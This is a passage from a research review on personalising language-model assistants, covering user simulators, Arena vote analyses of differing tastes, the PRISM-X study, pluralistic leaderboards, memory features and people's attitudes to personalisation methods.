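More recent training methods try to simulate a particular person rather than the average user. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a simulator when a judge can't tell its message from one the real user might have written, given that user's history. Earlier methods rewarded similarity to the one message the user sent, although the user could have said many other things. *HumanLM* (2026) trains a simulator to match the psychological state behind a response instead of copying its wording, and reports that the simulator's responses were human-like in a live study with users.

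Researchers have also begun to check simulators against real behaviour. *UXBench Pro* (2026) stops 150 real conversations partway through and compares the simulator's continuation with the user's. It scores meaning, style and signs of satisfaction separately, because a simulator can sound like someone without reacting as they would. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) tests whether simulated users succeed and fail at the same tasks as the people they represent. One version of the test builds the simulator's persona from the person's completed attempt at the same task, so a good score shows that the simulator can reproduce behaviour but not that it can predict it.

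Many of these evaluations depend on a language model as the judge. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) checked one such judge, GPT-5.4 mini, by having people decide which of two simulated conversations was more faithful to the real user. Their choices matched the judge's for 80.5% of pairs whose scores differed by one point and 97.4% of pairs whose scores differed by at least three. The researchers left out pairs with equal scores and did the labelling themselves, but the result suggests that large differences in the judge's scores are meaningful.

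A test of personalised replies requires a model to choose like a particular person, which is a different task from writing like them. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) comes closer to predicting such choices. It gives a language model one evaluator's past judgements, their reasons, and data on how they used the interface. The model first predicts whether the evaluator has any preference between two replies, then which one they prefer. The model can therefore predict indifference, whereas in PersonalLLM and P-SOUPS every user has a favourite.

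*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) examines how the choice of simulator in training affects an assistant's later work with people. The equivalent test for personalisation would be whether a better simulator leads developers to methods that real users prefer. Kirk and colleagues have released their human and simulated data in matched pairs, so developers can test newer simulators on the trials where GPT-4o did badly. They recommend randomising the order of replies, starting conversations from current news and matching the way people write.

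## Votes, products and surveys: evidence from systems in use

Votes on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, come from real people judging replies to their own requests, so they avoid the main weakness of simulated users. Fradkin and colleagues used 128,317 of these votes to estimate how much tastes differ, then predicted how much a company could gain by serving each person according to their tastes. Their predictions are far more favourable to both individual information and prompting than the results of PRISM-X are.

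### Estimating tastes from anonymous votes

The votes were cast from June to August 2024 and from April to July 2025, and cover English-language requests and replies from 105 models. In Fradkin and colleagues' statistical model, a reply's score is the sum of contributions from its accuracy, thirteen features such as length, tables and emoji, and the model that wrote it. Another language model graded accuracy from 0 to 10. The weight on most of these contributions varies with the user and the request. Arena voters can reject both replies as bad, which the statistical model treats as a third option.

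Accuracy mattered most, but mainly at the lower end of the scale. The average user would pick a reply graded 7 for accuracy over an otherwise similar one graded 3 about 73% of the time, but would pick a perfect reply over one graded 7 only 57% of the time. A reply one standard deviation longer than the other would be chosen 60% of the time. Only 9% of users preferred shorter replies, so a developer could learn the preference for length from pooled votes. Users disagreed much more about tables and emoji. The average user slightly preferred a reply with a table, but 42% of users preferred replies without one, and 46% disliked emoji.

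Fradkin and colleagues did not follow any voter from one vote to the next. They inferred how much tastes vary from patterns across all the votes, and the option to reject both replies is one source of such patterns. Suppose a table adds 2 points to a reply's score for someone who likes tables and subtracts 2 for someone who doesn't, and that the two replies and the option to reject them are otherwise equally attractive. The Bradley–Terry formula, extended to three options, then gives these shares of voters who reject both replies:

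| | Neither reply has a table | One reply has a table | Both replies have a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone is indifferent to tables** | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| **Everyone likes tables** | 33% | 11% | 6% |
| **Half like tables and half dislike them** | 33% | 29% | 43% |

When people disagree about tables, rejections fall if only one of the two replies has a table, because the pair offers something to both groups. Rejections rise if both replies have one, because people who dislike tables have no alternative. A taste shared by everyone could not produce both effects.

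The last row would look the same if every voter wanted tables on half of their visits, so the votes can't separate lasting differences between people from changes in what one person wants. Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge this, and all their predictions assume that each user's tastes stay the same between requests. If much of the variation is momentary, a record of someone's past choices is less useful than they predict.

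### The predicted gain from knowing the user

To predict the value of personalisation, Fradkin and colleagues collected replies from ten models to 4,916 requests and drew simulated users from the estimated range of tastes. They compared other systems with one that always serves Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model for the average user. The win rates below come from overlapping sets of requests, so small differences between them mean little.

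| System | Information about the user | Replies generated per request | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best of ten models' replies** | None | 10 | 54% |
| **Best of ten models' replies** | Exact tastes | 10 | 65% |
| **Best of ten models' replies** | 40 past choices | 10 | 60% |
| **Best of ten Gemini replies** | Exact tastes | 10 | 61% |
| **One model, chosen before it replies** | 40 past choices | 1 | 54% |
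| **Gemini with the user's tastes in its prompt** | Exact tastes | 1 | 68% |
| **The user's best model, with tastes in its prompt** | Exact tastes | 1 | 72% |
| **Best of six models' replies, with and without tastes in the prompt** | Exact tastes | 12 | 77% |

Knowing the user's tastes accounts for 69% of the best-of-ten system's total gain in score. This share probably overstates the value of individual information, because the system without that information summarises each request in only three numbers when choosing the reply that the average user would like best. A model with pooled fine-tuning might pick up more from the full request.

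The 65% win rate also requires exact knowledge of each user's tastes, which no company has. Fradkin and colleagues simulated a company that starts with the population's range of tastes and updates its estimate of a user's tastes after each choice the user makes. Ten choices closed 29% of the gap in score between the system with no individual information and the one with exact tastes, and 40 choices closed 58%. In a related test with 40 choices between random pairs of models, the correlation between estimated and true tastes averaged only 0.39. Even a rough estimate can therefore be useful, perhaps because it picks up a few strong tastes. However, the simulated users chose exactly according to the statistical model, and their tastes never changed.

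Forty choices is also a lot to ask of most people. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, note that Arena's dataset from January 2024 had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. A company with regular customers could collect more from each person, but would have to show them pairs of replies or learn from less direct signals.

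#### Stating tastes in the prompt

Telling one model what the user likes takes less compute than generating ten replies for every one the user sees. Fradkin and colleagues turned the strongest preferences of 100 simulated users into up to four instructions per user, such as to keep the answer short or leave out links. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered each of 100 requests with each user's instructions and once without any.

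The personalised replies would beat unpersonalised ones 68% of the time when judged by the estimated tastes of the user they were personalised for. They would win only 49% of the time by the average user's tastes, and they scored slightly worse than the unpersonalised replies by another user's tastes. The instructions therefore did not make replies better for everyone, a possibility that the human test of PReF had not ruled out.

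The 68% result is partly circular, because the same estimated tastes determined the instructions and scored the results. If a simulated user likes tables, the instructions ask for tables, Gemini adds one, and the score goes up. The result shows that Gemini follows such instructions with little loss of accuracy, but not that a person who usually likes tables would want one in a reply about a bereavement. PReF's human test offers some reassurance, because it used similar instructions and real people judged the replies.

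Links alone supplied 42% of the gain from the instructions. Estimated tastes varied more on links than on any other feature, although only 4% of the replies in the voting data had one. The statistical model gives a link the same value whether or not it works, and a language model instructed to include links may invent some. If links had no value to anyone, prompting would still help, but its win rate would fall to 61%, below the 64% for choosing among ten models' replies.

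The test also used the user's exact tastes to write the prompt. When Fradkin and colleagues instead used tastes learned from 40 choices, Gemini's replies kept 63% of the gain in score. With ten choices, they kept about a third of it.

### Why PRISM-X found a smaller benefit

In a direct comparison, a system that picks the best of ten responses using the user's tastes would beat one that picks without that information 62% of the time. In PRISM-X, personalised fine-tuning beat pooled fine-tuning in only 51% of participants' rankings. The results for prompting differ even more, since it beat the generic model on tastes estimated from Arena data but lost to it in PRISM-X.

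The length and format of the replies probably explain part of the difference. Arena replies averaged 800 tokens and could include tables, lists and headings, while PRISM-X asked for about 50 words. Arena users differ most in their tastes for features that a 50-word reply has little room for. In PRISM-X, personalised prompts also led to shorter replies, which put prompting at a disadvantage. In the Arena test, the instructions asked for brevity only when the simulated user wanted it.

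The prompts also differed in content. Fradkin and colleagues told Gemini what the reply should look like, whereas the PRISM-X prompts mostly described the person. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a much stronger model and might well have made better use of the PRISM-X profiles, but nobody has tested this with the same participants.

Kirk and colleagues measured people's preferences two years after they gave their choices, so the results reflect inconsistency and changes in taste. The Arena prediction leaves out changes in taste. It is best read as an estimate of what individual information could be worth under good conditions, whereas PRISM-X measured what two particular methods achieved. The Arena study also includes no fine-tuned model, so it can't show whether fine-tuning would work better than stating tastes in the prompt.

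### Do individual voters rank models differently?

If lasting tastes differ as much as Fradkin and colleagues assume, people who vote often should have their own rankings of models. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) tested this in *Personalized Benchmarking*, using an early Arena release. For each of the 115 users with at least 25 votes, they ranked up to 20 models from that user's votes and compared the ranking with the one from everyone's votes. They measured agreement by correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

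Gârbacea and colleagues calculated the rankings in two ways. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings, a chess system that adjusts both players' scores after each game. With the Bradley–Terry model, the average was 0.04 and 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. They conclude that the overall ranking is "actively misleading" as a guide to which model a person should use.

However, a few dozen votes would produce a ranking unlike the overall one even if everyone had the same tastes. The 115 users wrote 59 different requests each on average, so each of the 20 models appeared in about six of a typical user's comparisons. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, in which about 36% were ties or rejections of both replies. At that rate, only about four of the six comparisons would have a winner.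 If n is the number of such comparisons per model, v the variance of the models' true scores and p the chance that the first of two models wins, a rough formula for the expected correlation is

correlation ≈ √[ v / ( v + 1 / (n × p(1 − p)) ) ]

In the votes that Chen and colleagues studied, the stronger of two clearly different models won about two-thirds of the time. This fits a v of about 0.4 and an average p(1 − p) of about 0.21. With these values, the formula gives a correlation of 0.49 for a user with 59 votes and 0.34 for one with 25. The average correlation from the Elo ratings, 0.43, lies between the two, so users with identical tastes and noisy votes would produce about the same average.

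The much lower Bradley–Terry figure can't be evidence of stronger individual tastes, because it comes from the same votes. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that the Bradley–Terry model is more sensitive to individual preferences, but it may just be less stable with so little data. For example, a model that wins its only two comparisons has no finite best-fitting score, and two groups of models that a user never compared with each other can't be ranked against each other. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) tested how stable Bradley–Terry rankings are with 10 to 1,000 comparisons for each pair of models, whereas the average user in Gârbacea and colleagues' study supplied about 0.3. The 2025 paper also found that these rankings do badly when many comparisons end in a draw.

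Gârbacea and colleagues tested only whether the correlations differed from zero. A more informative test would split each user's votes in half and check whether one half predicts the other better than the overall ranking does. The researchers also found that the topics and style of a user's requests helped predict that user's model ratings. For Elo ratings, their predictor had 35% less error than predicting the average. However, they tested it on only 18 users and chose its design based on its performance on those same users. If the finding holds, a pooled model could also use much of this information, since topic and style are visible in the request.

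According to Chen and colleagues, Arena's user identifiers come from network addresses, as in WildChat, so one "user" may be several people. Mixing people together would hide individual tastes, so a dataset that separated them could reveal more disagreement than appears among the 115 users.

#### Differences between languages

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, looked for disagreement between groups by sorting about 89,000 decisive votes by language and type of task and fitting separate rankings of 52 models. A ranking "covers" a vote if it gives the winning model a high enough probability of winning. Five rankings together covered more than 96% of votes, while the overall ranking covered 21% at the same threshold.

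This result is weaker than it sounds, because a vote counts as covered if any one of the five rankings predicts it. A ranking with widely spaced scores and its exact reverse would together cover almost every vote, whatever people's tastes were. The researchers also tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it, and accepted groups with as few as 50 votes. With up to 52 scores to fit, a group that small can look consistent by chance.

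Some differences between languages are probably real, if only because models write some languages better than others. But a developer can respond to them without knowing anything about the individual, because the language is obvious from the request. Moondra and colleagues didn't know who cast each vote, and they acknowledge that they couldn't separate differences between users from inconsistency in one user's votes.

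### Leaderboards that represent more than one group

A company that doesn't personalise its models could still offer a few models or styles and let people choose. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, show why offering the top few from an ordinary ranking can be a poor choice. In their example, 60% of users rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse order. The Bradley–Terry ranking follows the majority, so its top three are a, b and c, which the other 40% consider the three worst models.

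They also construct a second population of ten equal groups with more varied tastes. Votes between each pair of models split as before, so the Bradley–Terry ranking is the same, but now everyone's favourite is among a, b and c. Pairwise votes therefore can't distinguish a divided population from one that the top three serve well, unless it is known which votes came from the same person. Fradkin and colleagues avoid this problem only by adding information about the replies, using the votes that reject both replies, and assuming a particular shape for the distribution of tastes.

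Haghtalab and colleagues propose a standard called local stability. A list of k models meets it if, for every model left off the list, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to everything on the list. In the divided population, 40% prefer f to all of a, b and c, which is more than the one-third allowed, so f should replace one of them. A full ranking must meet the standard at every length, from the top one to the top twenty.

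Their method builds the list in rounds, each time adding models that suit people whom the earlier choices served badly. For a list of k models, the proof guarantees only that no more than about 16/k of users would prefer an excluded model, which rules out nothing when the list has 16 models or fewer. The method did much better in simulations based on Arena data, where it met the 1/k standard at every list length. The top five models in the Bradley–Terry ranking failed that standard when users within each group mostly agreed, and in one setting the top four did too.

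These simulations grouped users by type of request, such as coding or creative writing, so they don't show that lasting differences between people would cause the same failures. The method also has to choose which models each person compares next, and it needs more comparisons from each person as the list of models gets longer, so Arena's existing votes can't supply the data it needs.

Pooled, anonymous votes also can't reliably rank models by their average benefit to users, because they don't show how strongly people feel. Aiyer and Shao studied a remedy in which each person repeats the same comparison, since someone who picks A nine times out of ten probably has a stronger preference than someone who picks it six times. They prove that the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average benefit between two models. The proof assumes that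 answers are independent, which is hard to arrange when people remember their earlier answers.

### Memory and instructions in current products

Kirk and colleagues describe personalisation as standard in assistants from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and say that deployed systems mostly rely on personalised prompting. Most companies haven't adopted the fine-tuning or routing approach.

ChatGPT users can personalise replies through memory and custom instructions. A survey in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) directs participants to the "Personalization" page in ChatGPT's settings, where they can switch memory on or off, read what it has stored and remove entries. They can also write custom instructions, which are a user profile in their own words. The survey asks whether people knew about memory, a reasonable question because a feature that collects information automatically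 can change replies without the user noticing.

Published results from real use are scarce, but they suggest that better memory has little effect on satisfaction. *MemUse* (2026) compared seven versions of a GPT-4.1 mini assistant across 1,270 sessions. None of the memory systems made users measurably more satisfied than a version that kept only a summary of past conversations, even in sessions that involved memory. Satisfaction was almost uncorrelated (0.008) with a score for how naturally the assistant used what it remembered.

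The sample was large enough to rule out differences of more than a quarter of a standard deviation, equivalent to a win rate of about 57%. Smaller differences could still matter to a company with millions of users. The comparison was with a simpler form of memory, so it doesn't show that memory as a whole is useless. The result is consistent with the four-week British trial and the five-day study of conversations about relationships.

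One reason may be that good and bad uses of memory partly cancel out. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, found that models often bring in memories irrelevant to the request and then misread what the user wants. Having the model reason about whether a stored preference is relevant before using it fixed 80% of the bad cases they had collected from a large commercial assistant. That figure doesn't show how often such cases occur, or whether the extra step also suppresses helpful memories.

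Companies also need to be careful when they measure satisfaction over time. Chen and colleagues followed votes on pairs of unchanged models and found that the share of votes rejecting both replies rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. The increase appeared even when they compared the same voters over time. People's standards rose as better models came out, but their view of which reply was better did not change in 2024, when the stronger model's share of the remaining votes stayed flat.

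A company that introduced personalisation and compared ratings before and after could therefore see satisfaction fall even if the feature helped. To measure the feature's effect, it would need to give some users the old version over the same period. The drift could also affect the estimates of Fradkin and colleagues, who combined votes from 2024 and 2025 and used rejections to help measure tastes. Their statistical model lets the appeal of rejecting both replies vary with the request but not with the date. The separate score it gives each language model may absorb part of the drift, since newer language models appear mainly in the later votes.

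### Attitudes to different kinds of personalisation

People may dislike how a system learns about them even when they like its replies. After the PRISM-X conversations, Kirk and colleagues asked participants about six ways of personalising a model. Participants rated each one from 0 to 100 on how useful it seemed, how comfortable they were with it and how much autonomy it left them. The three ratings were closely related, so the researchers combined them into one measure of acceptability.

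Active methods, in which people deliberately express their preferences, averaged 74.2, compared with 52.5 for passive methods, in which a system infers preferences from other information. The most acceptable methods used people's stated preferences or their ratings of replies, and the least acceptable used physiological responses or psychological characteristics. Chat history came in between, and participants considered it useful but rated it lower for autonomy.

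Kirk and colleagues point out that personalised fine-tuning in PRISM-X learned from ratings, one of the methods people found most acceptable. But some forms of prompting also use acceptable methods. Custom instructions are stated preferences, and a developer can put a person's past choices in the prompt. The survey therefore supports asking people what they want, whether the answer reaches the model through fine-tuning or a prompt. It counts more against automatic memory, which depends on chat history, and against the demographic prompts that did badly in PRISM-X.

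The participants may be unusually comfortable with giving explicit feedback, since all of them had agreed to rate replies for the original study and had come back two years later to do it again. It is also easier to say that a questionnaire is acceptable than to fill one in, and few people may bother when they just want an answer.

Interest in personalisation seems to have grown. In 2023, 42.2% of PRISM-X participants asked for personalised guidance when describing how an AI model should behave. In 2025, 49.8% of the same people did, and no other kind of request became significantly more common. Over the same period, the share who used language models every day rose from 5.3% to 32.3%, so the change may reflect greater experience with models that had no information about them.

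Kirk and colleagues asked participants the most they would pay for a weekly subscription. Participants offered 43 cents more for personalised fine-tuning than for the base model, and 33 cents more for pooled fine-tuning than for the base model. The payments were hypothetical, and the ten-cent difference between personalised and pooled fine-tuning was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests.
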